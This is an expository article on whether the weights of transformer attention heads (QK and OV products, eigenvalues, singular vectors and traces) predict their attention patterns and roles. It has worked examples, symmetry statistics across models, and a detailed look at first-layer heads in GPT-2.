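# How reliably the weights of attention heads predict their behaviour, from early to late transformer layers

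## What does a weight-space analysis of an attention head read?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head's behaviour depends on the text and on the head's weights, four matrices of numbers that stay fixed after training.

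A weight-space analysis infers an attention head's behaviour from its weights alone, whereas the usual method is to run the model on some text and look at where the head attends. It multiplies the head's matrices together, often with the model's vocabulary matrices on either side, and uses the product to predict, for instance, that one head attends to earlier copies of the current token or that another turns a country into its capital. Researchers first showed this working in models with one or two layers, but GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of the research uses, has twelve. A claim that holds for a head in its first layer might fail for a head in its tenth, or hold with the opposite sign.

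The main appeal of analysing a head's weights without any text is that a correct conclusion would cover every prompt. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, point out that heads behave differently on different inputs, so any sample of text can miss some of what a head does. Catching everything might mean running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible for anyone who doesn't have the corpus. They add that the examples which activate a head most strongly can be misleading. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, had already objected that an interpretation obtained from particular inputs may not generalise to others. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, label heads in one of Anthropic's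 Claude models by what they do on a single prompt, and warn that they don't expect the same heads to play only that role on broader text.

### The transformer block

The model starts by replacing each token with its embedding, a learned vector of length d (768 in GPT-2 small). Each layer then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own vector. Layers read from it by a linear projection and write to it by addition, and the stream itself does no processing. By the seventh layer, the vector at a position is the token's embedding plus everything the six earlier layers have written there.

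A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small two-matrix network with a non-linear function in the middle that works on each position separately. In the pre-norm design, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe as the consistent choice of modern models, each of these blocks works on a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result to the original. The classic normalisation, LayerNorm, acts on a vector z like this:

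```
LayerNorm(z) = gain * (z - mean(z)) / std(z) + bias
```

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the entries of z. The gain and bias are learned vectors, and the multiplication is entry by entry. After the last layer, a final normalisation and an unembedding matrix W_U turn the stream into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

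Each head in an attention block works independently. To update a position, the head reads a column vector x_q at that position and a column vector x_k at that position and each earlier one. (In a pre-norm model these are the normalised copies.) The head computes a query, W_Q x_q, and, for each x_k, a key, W_K x_k, and a value, W_V x_k. In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value each have length 64, the head dimension. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension, here 8. A softmax over the available key positions turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values using these weights. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to length 768, and the head adds the result to the stream.

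### The QK and OV matrices

Queries and keys never act alone. They meet only in a dot product, and writing that out puts two matrices side by side:

```
score = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) / sqrt(d_head)
      = x_q^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_k / sqrt(d_head)
      = x_q^T W_QK x_k / sqrt(d_head)
```

The output simplifies in the same way, with A_qk for the weight that the attention pattern gives to position k:

```
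output = W_O * sum over k of (A_qk W_V x_k)
       = sum over k of (A_qk W_OV x_k),   where W_OV = W_O W_V
```

So two products replace four matrices. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, given the vectors it reads, and the OV matrix determines what the head writes once it attends there. The products are more useful to study than their factors because we can multiply W_Q by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and make a compensating change to W_K without changing the attention scores. The individual entries of W_Q therefore have no fixed meaning, but those of W_QK do, at least for a given choice of axes in the residual stream.

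Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64. Rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix can distinguish. W_K reduces a vector of length 768 to 64 numbers, and no later step can recover the lost information, so W_QK has rank at most 64. The same limit applies to W_OV. Since the stream has 768 dimensions, at least 704 independent directions at the key position have no effect on the head's scores.

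Differences in notation between papers cause confusion. Many papers, including Dar et al., Ferrando et al. and Elhelo et al., write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of every product, so the OV matrix becomes W_V W_O and the QK matrix becomes W_Q W_K^T.

### Tables of tokens

A 768 × 768 matrix of numbers is unreadable as it stands, since its axes don't correspond to anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues made it readable by multiplying through to the vocabulary. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, with one column per token. Then

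```
W_E^T W_QK W_E
```

is a table with one row and one column for every token. The entry in row i and column j is the score (before division by 8) that the head would compute if the query position held the bare embedding of token i and the key position the bare embedding of token j. For the OV matrix the corresponding table is

```
W_U W_OV W_E
```

and its entry in row i and column j is the amount that the head would add to the logit of token i if it put all its attention on token j. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. The rank of each is still at most 64.

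In a one-layer model, the two tables together describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of an earlier token, the current token and a next token. One head might raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The score table holds the links from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the effect table holds the links from "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Each table links only two of the three tokens, so the same head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs by examining the weights, and people would probably not have thought to look for them in text.

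In a small enough model, one can look at the whole tables. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows them for a one-head model whose tokens are numbers, with the score split into a part from tokens and a part from positions. The position part is tiny. The token part grows steadily with the key and hardly depends on the query, so the head attends to large numbers whatever the current token is. In the effect table, every token above 5 raises its own logit more than any other logit, so the head copies whatever it attends to, except the smallest numbers.

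All of this assumes that the head reads a bare embedding. A head in the first layer reads something close to that, apart from normalisation and any position information the model adds. A head in a later layer reads a sum in which the embedding is one of many terms. Dar and colleagues nonetheless interpret weights at every depth of GPT-2 medium by projecting them onto the vocabulary, assuming that the residual stream keeps roughly the same coordinates throughout. That is a substantive assumption about trained models, and the algebra neither supports nor contradicts it.

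### What the 2021 framework left out

The tables come from a paper by Elhage and colleagues, who studied deliberately simple transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They describe leaving out the MLPs as a very substantive change. In an ordinary transformer, MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters. An MLP is also non-linear, so no fixed matrix can replace it, and no exact token table exists for a head that reads its output.

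They considered two further simplifications more superficial. They set biases aside, which loses nothing in principle, since a model can store a bias as an ordinary weight on an extra stream dimension that always equals one. They also ignored layer normalisation, reasoning that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling factor that varies from vector to vector. Their models handled position in an unusual way, adding position vectors just before the query and key matrices, so the residual stream itself carried no position information. Dar and colleagues also dropped biases and normalisation when they moved to a full-sized GPT-2 with its MLPs in place. The formula for a token table looks the same for a one-layer toy model and a large model, so it's easy to forget that it is close to an identity only in the toy model.

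### Eigenvalues and singular values

The full table W_U W_OV W_E has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so people summarise it using its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue of the table corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits when the head attends to it, which is a kind of copying, and a negative eigenvalue corresponds to one that lowers its own logits. Elhage and colleagues used the share of positive eigenvalues as a copying score, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied. The score takes little compute because AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, which allows a 64 × 64 matrix to replace the full table.

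They were careful to call this evidence and not proof. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, and the diagonal of the effect table holds each token's effect on itself, so positive eigenvalues do guarantee copying on average. They don't guarantee it for any given token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

```
-1  -2
 3   4
```

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1. This can happen because the matrix isn't symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. QK matrices are generally not symmetric either, and some of their eigenvalues can be complex.

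Singular value decomposition avoids complex numbers and non-perpendicular directions. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, at most 64 of them for a head in GPT-2 small:

```
W = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + ... + s_64 u_64 v_64^T
```

The singular values s_i are never negative. The left singular vectors u_i are perpendicular to one another and of length one, and so are the right singular vectors v_i. For a QK matrix, piece i contributes s_i (u_i · x_q)(v_i · x_k) to the score before scaling, which is the query position's component along u_i times the key position's component along v_i, multiplied by s_i. For an OV matrix in column notation, the head reads along v_i and writes along u_i. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), an analysis of heads in the image-and-text model CLIP, uses row notation, which swaps the two, so there the head reads along the left vectors.

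The decomposition fixes each pair u_i and v_i only up to a joint sign, because reversing both vectors leaves their product unchanged. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, ran two standard MATLAB routines on one small matrix and got opposite signs for three of the four pairs. A statement such as "this token lies on the positive side of v_3" therefore means nothing by itself. The dot product u_i · v_i stays the same when both signs flip. It is positive when the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater. Singular values alone don't give this information, since they are the same for the identity matrix, which copies everything, and its negative, which erases everything.

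The algebra also does not guarantee that a singular vector matches anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when it does in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one head, whose task was to attend whenever one chosen feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose left singular vector lay along the query feature and whose right singular vector lay along the key feature. They proved that, for a single pair of features, the match is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are the features corrected for their overlap. The evidence is less direct for GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of openly released models, because nobody can observe their true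 features. For these models, they tested for a consequence that alignment would have and found it.

### Four things that weights might predict

"The weights predict the head's behaviour" can mean at least four things, and papers that report success or failure often use different meanings.

Of a head's behaviours, the attention score depends most directly on the weights. Given x_q and x_k, the QK matrix determines the score exactly, apart from any approximation in how biases and position are treated. But the weights don't contain these two vectors, so predicting a score requires guessing which vectors the head will receive. The token table is based on the simplest available guess. If the guess is bad, the predicted score may be too small or have the wrong sign.

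The attention pattern is one step further removed from the weights than the scores are, because the softmax makes each key's share of attention depend on the scores of all the keys. If three keys have scores 2, 1 and 0, the first gets about 67% of the attention. Adding a fourth key with score 5 cuts the first key's share to about 5%, though its own score hasn't changed. Conversely, raising a query's scores by the same amount for every key changes the score table but not the pattern. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues noted that QK entries aren't comparable between queries, and they saw no clearly right way to normalise them. Kamath and colleagues have the actual vectors from a running model and can split each score into contributions from pairs of features, but they too concede that this doesn't directly explain the pattern.

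A head's role is its effect on what the model predicts, such as copying names or mapping countries to capitals. This effect depends mostly on the OV matrix, and the weights can predict it well. Elhelo and Geva scored heads on 20 such relations from their effect tables alone, by checking how often the right answer ranked near the top of a token's effects. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, these scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with the heads' real outputs for the great majority of relations. Removing the heads the method picked for capitals cut accuracy on capital-city questions from 0.97 to zero, while removing random heads cut it only to 0.95.

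That is strong evidence about roles but not about attention. The figures of 0.71 to 0.95 come from a setting in which Elhelo and Geva forced each head to attend from the word in question only to that word. When attention was left free, most correlations held up, but the one for mapping a word to its last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Likewise, even a perfect prediction of a head's attention pattern would not determine its role. Reversing the sign of a head's OV matrix leaves its attention pattern unchanged on the same inputs, but a head that promoted the tokens it attended to now suppresses them.

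Finally, weights might show whether a later head reads what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues measured this by the size of the product of the two heads' matrices, relative to the sizes of the matrices. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads known from experiments to interact did not reliably score higher than a random pair, but splitting the matrices into their singular components gave a much clearer signal. Even a dependable measure would not answer the other three questions. The size of a product is never negative, so a high value does not show whether the earlier head raises or lowers the later head's attention scores.

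## When does an eigenvalue predict what a head attends to?

When most eigenvalues of a head's OV matrix are positive, the head tends to copy. Whether the eigenvalues of its QK matrix similarly predict what it attends to depends on the vectors the head receives as well as on its weights. On this reading, mostly positive eigenvalues mean that a token's attention scores are high for tokens like itself, and mostly negative ones mean that they are low. The algebra gives an exact condition for when this reading is correct.

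The attention score from a token to itself is the easiest to analyse. A head in a GPT-style model can always attend from a position to itself, so this score always affects how the head divides its attention. It also approximates the score from a token to an earlier copy of that token, if the two copies have similar vectors.

### The symmetric part

Write W for the QK matrix. Like any square matrix, it splits into two parts:

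```
W = (W + W^T)/2 + (W - W^T)/2
```

The left-hand part is symmetric, so transposing it changes nothing. Transposing the right-hand part, the skew part N, reverses its sign. For any vector x, the product x^T N x is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, x^T N^T x, which is -x^T N x. It must therefore be zero, so the skew part contributes nothing to the score that a vector gives itself. The skew part affects only the scores between different vectors, where it accounts for the whole difference between the score that x gives y and the score that y gives x.

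A symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the symmetric part and e_i its eigenvectors, scaled to length one, the self-score (before division by the square root of the head dimension) is

```
x^T W x = sum over i of λ_i (e_i · x)^2
```

The squares are never negative, so each term has the sign of its eigenvalue. A vector along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue therefore has a positive score with itself. Most vectors have components along many eigenvectors, and the sign of their score with themselves depends on the sizes of those components.

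These eigenvalues are not the eigenvalues of W itself. The two sets have the same sum, because both add up to the trace, tr(W), which is the sum of the diagonal entries, and taking the symmetric part leaves the diagonal unchanged. The number of positive eigenvalues can be quite different, though. The self-score is also the dot product of a token's own query q and key k, and each of its 64 terms in GPT-2 small is a difference of two squares:

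```
q_j k_j = ((q_j + k_j)^2 - (q_j - k_j)^2) / 4
```

That makes 64 squares with a plus sign and 64 with a minus sign. The symmetric part therefore has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, unless the 128 rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly dependent, which is unlikely in 768 dimensions. The share of nonzero eigenvalues that are positive is uninformative because it is one half for every head, and only the sizes of the eigenvalues differ between heads.

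### Weighting each eigenvalue by variance

To get from single vectors to text, suppose that the vectors at different positions are independent draws from one distribution with mean m and covariance S. The matrix S, the activation covariance, records how much the inputs vary in each direction: the variance along a unit vector e is e^T S e. For two independent draws x and y, the average scores are

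```
average of x^T W x = tr(W S) + m^T W m
average of x^T W y = m^T W m
```

The upper line holds because x^T W x equals tr(W x x^T), and the average of x x^T is S + m m^T. In the lower line, independence lets us average each vector separately. Self-preference, the average score a token gives itself minus the average score it gives other tokens, is the difference between the two lines, divided by the square root of the head dimension:

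```
self-preference = tr(W S) / sqrt(d_head)
tr(W S) = sum over i of λ_i * (variance along e_i)
```

Each eigenvalue is weighted by how much the inputs vary along its eigenvector. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, S is a multiple of the identity and the trace tr(W) has the right sign. The sign is also right if the variance is uneven but unrelated to the eigenvalues. It is wrong when the inputs vary most along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the opposite sign to tr(W).

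If the singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of terms s_i u_i v_i^T, then tr(W S) is the sum of each s_i times the covariance between the input's components along u_i and v_i. The plain trace, tr(W), uses the dot product u_i · v_i instead of that covariance. When u_i and v_i are less than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is positive, but the input's components along them can still have negative covariance on real text. The term is then positive in tr(W), although its actual contribution to tr(W S) is negative.

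### An example in two dimensions

Take a QK matrix with 3 and -1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 3 and -1, and its trace is 2. If the inputs have variance 1 along both axes, then

```
tr(W S) = 3 * 1 + (-1) * 1 = 2
```

If the variances are 0.2 and 1.4 instead, then

```
tr(W S) = 3 * 0.2 + (-1) * 1.4 = -0.8
```

The weights are the same and the sign is different. To see it in individual scores, let every input vector be (±a, ±b), with the four sign combinations equally likely. The variances are then a² and b², and the query vector (a, b) gives these scores, before scaling:

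| Key vector | Variances 1 and 1 | Variances 0.2 and 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b), the same vector | 2 | -0.8 |
| (a, -b) | 4 | 2 |
| (-a, b) | -4 | -2 |
| (-a, -b), the opposite vector | -2 | 0.8 |
| Average over all four | 0 | 0 |

With equal variances, the query scores its own vector above average and the opposite vector below average. With unequal variances, it does the reverse. Even with equal variances, the highest score goes to (a, -b), so a token with positive self-preference scores itself above average but doesn't necessarily attend mostly to itself.

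The sign changes once the variance along the second axis is more than three times that along the first. More generally, let P be the sum of the positive eigenvalues of the symmetric part and Q the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. A positive trace correctly predicts a positive sign if P/Q exceeds the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. The example fails this condition because P/Q is 3 and the variance ratio is 7. The symmetric part of an ordinary head has eigenvalues of both signs, so some input covariance could always reverse the sign, and the weights alone cannot determine it. If P is far larger than Q, though, the variances would have to be very unequal to reverse it.

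The share of positive eigenvalues of W itself is a weaker guide than the trace because it doesn't reflect their size. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 5, -1, -1 and -1 has a trace of 2, even though only one of its four eigenvalues is positive.

Real tokens aren't independent, so the formula changes. If C is the covariance between the vectors at the key and query positions, self-preference is proportional to tr(W(S - C)). C need not be symmetric, so the skew part of W, which contributes nothing to a token's self-score, can change the average score the token gives to others. If some positions have a different mean from the rest, the terms in m no longer cancel.

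### Biases and the softmax

The softmax cancels any term that is the same for every key, which disposes of some biases but not all. Many models, GPT-2 included, add a learned bias b_Q to the query and another, b_K, to the key. The dot product then has four terms:

```
(W_Q x_q + b_Q)^T (W_K x_k + b_K)
    = x_q^T W x_k  +  b_Q^T W_K x_k  +  x_q^T W_Q^T b_K  +  b_Q^T b_K
```

The two terms containing b_K don't depend on x_k, so they cancel and the key bias never affects attention. The query bias remains in the term b_Q^T W_K x_k, which raises or lowers the score of a given key by the same amount whatever the query. If all positions have the same mean, this term has the same average for the token itself and for other tokens, so it doesn't affect self-preference. It can still affect where a head attends. If the term is large, the head might attend to commas from everywhere in a sentence, and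 the eigenvalues of W would not show this.

The mean input, m, acts like a query bias. If we write each input as m plus a deviation, the score contains the term m^T W times the key's deviation, which also doesn't depend on the query. LayerNorm's bias adds to m, so it has the same effect.

Weights on a constant direction can also change the plain trace without affecting attention. Suppose a model stores its biases on an extra stream dimension that always equals one, and we add 100 to the diagonal entry of W for that dimension. The trace and every score rise by 100, but no attention pattern changes. The weighted trace tr(W S) does not change either, because that dimension has zero variance.

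### Eigenvalues as a copying score

Elhage and colleagues' copying score for OV matrices uses the eigenvalues of the effect table W_U W_OV W_E, not those of its symmetric part. A version that accounts for the eigenvalues' magnitudes divides their sum by the sum of their absolute values, giving a number from -1 to 1. This ratio is real because complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

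Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, and the exceptions come from eigenvectors that aren't perpendicular. In the earlier two-token table, with rows (-1, -2) and (3, 4), the eigenvectors for the eigenvalues 1 and 2 are (1, -1) and (2, -3), only about 11 degrees apart. To express the first token in terms of them, we have to subtract one long vector from another:

```
(1, 0) = 3 * (1, -1) - 1 * (2, -3)
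```

The table multiplies each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, which doubles the part we subtracted and leaves the rest alone:

```
3 * (1, -1) - 2 * (2, -3) = (-1, 3)
```

This couldn't happen if the eigenvectors were perpendicular, because a token's effect on itself would then be a sum of squares, each multiplied by an eigenvalue, as in the formula for the self-score. The symmetric part of this table has eigenvalues of about 4.05 and -1.05, and the negative one reveals the exception.

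The symmetric part of an ordinary head's effect table has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, by the same argument as for QK matrices. Even a head with a perfect copying score therefore has some combination of tokens that lowers its own logits.

The average that the eigenvalues guarantee also weights every vocabulary token equally, but some tokens are far more common in text than others. Token frequency therefore matters here as variance does for attention. In the small table, the two tokens change their own logits by -1 and 4. If 90% of the tokens that the head attends to are the first one, its average effect on the attended token's logit is 0.9 × (-1) + 0.1 × 4, or -0.5. The head would mostly suppress the tokens it attends to, even though all its eigenvalues are positive.

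A table can have a positive copying score and no effect on the model's predictions. If every entry is 5, for example, the table's only non-zero eigenvalue is positive, so its copying score is perfect. But the table adds 5 to every logit, and the final softmax cancels any amount added equally to all logits. Subtracting each column's average from its entries before computing the eigenvalues removes this error.

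### The same trace in a theory of attention

Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, arrived at a trace of the same form while studying a different question, when attention concentrates on a few tokens. They modelled text as a random walk, in which each token's vector is the previous one plus a random step with covariance Σ. Tokens in this model are strongly correlated, whereas the analysis above assumed they were independent.

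The average score between the last token and token i then grows in proportion to i times tr(W_QK Σ). The last vector is the vector at position i plus all the later steps, which average to zero, so the average score is that of token i with itself. A positive trace therefore favours recent tokens and a negative one favours early tokens. This isn't the self-preference formula, because Σ is the covariance of a single step rather than of the tokens, but the sign has a similar meaning. It determines whether the most recent tokens, which share the most with the current one, score higher or lower as a result.

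Bao and colleagues replaced the softmax with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. They computed the probability that a token's weight falls between the cut-offs, where a change in its score still affects the output. They call attention localised if only a few tokens have a substantial probability of this. In their theory, this happens when the eigenvalues of W_QK Σ cluster around a value other than zero, so that their sum (the trace) is large while the sum of their squares is small. If the trace is near zero, every position has a similar probability.

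The theory describes which tokens pass a training signal to the weights, and only indirectly where the head attends, so localisation in this sense is different from a peaked attention pattern. When the trace is more than twice the temperature (the number that divides the scores), the theory predicts localisation on tokens around the middle of the text. For a positive trace, this happens because the most recent tokens have reached the upper cut-off, where their weight is greatest but no longer responds to small changes.

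In practice, they left out the covariance Σ and used the eigenvalues of W_QK as a proxy for those of W_QK Σ. They supported this with simulations of 300 random walks, each with 40 tokens in 128 dimensions, in which the proxy worked whether Σ was even or uneven. But they drew the eigenvectors of W_QK at random, independently of Σ, so the variances had no systematic relation to the eigenvalues. Uneven variance doesn't undermine the proxy in that case, but it's doubtful that a trained head resembles it.

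Their training experiments mostly used a one-layer, one-head model on Wikipedia text. They added a penalty that kept the trace of W_QK near 1 and its entries small. A stronger penalty on the trace came with smaller eigenvalues, more evenly spread attention and better predictions. A few positions still stood out, though not in the solid blocks that the random-walk theory predicts. They also report similar overall trends in deeper models. These results connect the spectrum to training but don't test whether the eigenvalues of an existing head predict its attention.

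### How symmetric are trained QK matrices?

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) shows that training W_QK directly changes it by adding multiples of x_i x_j^T, where x_i is the vector of a token the model is predicting and x_j is the vector of a token it uses as context. Real training updates W_Q and W_K separately, which multiplies these terms by further matrices. A head's eigenvectors therefore come partly from the directions in which its inputs vary.

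They mainly compare how encoder-only and decoder-only models are trained. An encoder-only model such as BERT fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Any two tokens can help predict each other, so training tends to add x_i x_j^T and x_j x_i^T in similar amounts, and their sum is roughly symmetric. A decoder-only model such as GPT-2 predicts each token only from earlier ones, so each pair contributes only one of these terms.

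They measure the result with a symmetry score, which compares the sum of squared entries in the symmetric part with the sum in the skew part. A score of 1 means fully symmetric, -1 fully skew, and a large random matrix scores about zero. A separate directionality score compares the rows and columns of unusually large norm. It is negative when large columns dominate, meaning that a few coordinates of the key vector have an outsized influence on the scores. Rotating the axes of the residual stream leaves the symmetry score unchanged but can alter the directionality score. These are their medians across layers for some of the models:

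| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder-only | 0.51 | -0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder-only | 0.49 | -0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder-only | 0.18 | -0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 0.15 | -0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | decoder-only | 0.12 | -0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B | decoder-only | 0.12 | -0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder-only | 0.00 | -0.58 |

The gap in symmetry is clear for the older encoders, but ModernBERT is close to GPT-2. The difference in directionality is less consistent than Saponati and colleagues suggest when they say it holds across all models. The tiny BERT scores -0.79, further from zero than GPT-2, and their table lists Llama 3 8B twice, at -0.65 and 0.01.

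A symmetry score near zero means that the symmetric and antisymmetric parts are about equally large, not that the symmetric part is small. On a scale from -1 to 1, GPT-2's score of 0.15 puts about 58% of the sum of squares in the symmetric part, against about 76% for BERT-base. The printed formula contains an extra factor of two, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2. If the scores were computed with that formula, the shares are closer to 54% and 63%.

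The symmetric part alone determines a token's score with itself, however large the skew part is. The symmetry score does not determine the sign of self-preference, because a perfectly symmetric matrix can have positive eigenvalues, negative ones or both.

When a head's QK matrix has low symmetry, its symmetric part is a poor guide to what the head attends to. Take a head that attends from tokens with feature u to tokens with feature v, where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. Its QK matrix is u v^T, which has a symmetry score of zero. The symmetric part has eigenvalues 1/2 and -1/2, with eigenvectors along u + v and u - v. Someone reading only these would conclude that tokens with u + v attend to each other and tokens with u - v avoid each other. Recovering the one-way rule from u to v also requires the skew part. The singular vectors of the full matrix give u and v directly.

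Saponati and colleagues trained 12-layer encoder-only and decoder-only models from scratch. In the encoder-only models, late layers became more symmetric than early ones. The decoder-only models learned matrices with almost no net symmetry, and the skew part was strong in the middle layers. Large columns were more dominant in late layers, especially in the decoder-only models. In the released GPT-2, the symmetry score varies little, with the middle half of the layers between about 0.13 and 0.18. These scores appear to describe all the heads of a layer added together, so individual heads could differ widely. But there is no evidence in the whole-layer scores that the symmetric part fades with depth in most of GPT-2. The activation covariance, which does change from layer to layer, is a more likely source of wrong signs.

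## How well do weights predict attention in the first layers?

Weight-space predictions should do best in the first layer, because we know every vector that a head there can receive. In GPT-2 small, each vector is the normalised sum of one of 50,257 token embeddings and one of 1,024 position embeddings. This gives about 51 million possible vectors, and we can compute all of them from the weights alone. This is no longer true in the second layer, where the vector at each position also contains what the first layer's heads have added from other positions.

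### Models with one layer

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* provides the strictest test, using weights to prove how accurate a model is. Its models have one layer and one head, with no MLP or normalisation, and must return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All 151 trained models attend to large numbers and copy them, like the model described earlier. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. One singular component dominates each table of attention scores, with a singular value of about 7,800 against 13 for the next. Raising a number by one raises its score by 1.24 on average, which gives it about 3.4 times as much attention. Deleting the part of the scores that depends on position barely changes accuracy.

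Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the tables and the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Because of this averaging, a model that is right on the simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, is also right on the inputs that mix them. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about four million times less computation and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Even shorter proofs are based on each table separately and the worst case for how they combine. These guarantee about 70%, and the shortest guarantee only 28%.

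The tables can predict attention well even when the guarantees are weak. A rank-one approximation of the score table has only a small error, for example, but the guarantee becomes worthless if a proof approximates the embedding, query and key matrices separately and assumes that their errors combine in the worst possible way. More layers would give errors more chances to compound. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extends the approach to features learned from a model's activations, but does not yet treat normalisation in detail.

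Eigenvalues can be harder to interpret than tables, even in a tiny model. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a model with one layer and two heads on inputs that give two names and then repeat one of them. The model must return the name that occurs only once, which is Mary in "John Mary John" and John in "John Mary Mary". It has a vocabulary of eight tokens, an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP or normalisation, and it gets every case right.

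For each of two heads, Adhikari divided the sum of the token score table's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result was -0.06 for one head, which Adhikari reads as neutral attention. The other head has an eigenvalue of about -17.5 and a result of -0.65, and Adhikari reads it as strongly inhibitory. But the "neutral" head clearly prefers the first two names, and it still attended to them when Adhikari gave every name the same averaged embedding. It therefore works by position, which the token score table leaves out.

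The figure of -0.65 is also less informative than it looks. Eigenvalues summarise how tokens score themselves, but in a one-layer model only attention from the last position affects the prediction, and the last token is always a marker. The score this marker gives a name depends on the name and its position, not on whether the name occurs twice. The model probably uses one head to add the first two names and the other to subtract the third. That would fit Adhikari's finding that one head writes roughly the sum of the two candidate names and the other roughly their difference.

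Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, predict the weights from the training text, rather than attention from the weights. They prove that, early in training, the QK matrix of an attention-only model stays close to a table of word statistics, in which the entry for two tokens is large if one of them helps to predict what comes after the other. They checked this on a three-layer model trained on short stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Every word in this model has its own dimension, so each entry in the QK matrix already corresponds to a pair of words. Separate dimensions also rule out the interference that can make individual weights misleading, even in one-layer models, when many features share few dimensions.

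The attention weights matched the theory very closely. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices differ only by a positive scale factor, never fell below 0.9995 for these weights in 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate ten times higher, it was above 0.7 after 100 passes. This match explains where the weights come from but doesn't test whether they predict attention on text. Im and colleagues also compared their statistics with Pythia-1.4B during its first 512 training steps. Early on, attention weights agreed strongly with the theory in every layer except the first. As training continued, the earlier layers diverged from the theory sooner than the later ones. This simple theory therefore doesn't describe well what first-layer heads learn, even though they may be easy to analyse.

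### The first layer of GPT-2

A real language model adds normalisation, biases and position embeddings. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, handle all three exactly for GPT-2's first layer. They absorb the linear parts of the normalisation into the query and key weights, a step called folding, which leaves only the division by the standard deviation σ. If e is a token embedding and p a position embedding, the head then reads (e + p)/σ at each position. Multiplying out the score gives six terms:

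```
8 * score = (e_q^T W e_k + p_q^T W p_k + p_q^T W e_k + e_q^T W p_k) / (σ_q σ_k)
          + (b^T e_k + b^T p_k) / σ_k
```

Here W is the folded QK matrix and b comes from the biases on the query side. The formula drops only terms that are the same for every key, so it gives the exact attention pattern. The six terms have quite different effects:

| Term | Depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| e_q^T W e_k | both tokens | links tokens that form words or names in some heads, and copies of the same token in others |
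| p_q^T W p_k | both positions | rises and falls in waves, but favours nearby tokens |
| b^T p_k | key position | rises steadily with position, so it favours recent tokens |
| b^T e_k | key token | favours rare tokens, especially in head 7 |
| p_q^T W e_k and e_q^T W p_k | one token and one position | contribute less to the attention pattern |

In head 7 (researchers number heads and layers from zero), the token term reconstructs words that the tokenizer has split. If the current token is "iens", " sap" and "Al" score highest among all 50,257 tokens, and they would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top tokens include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

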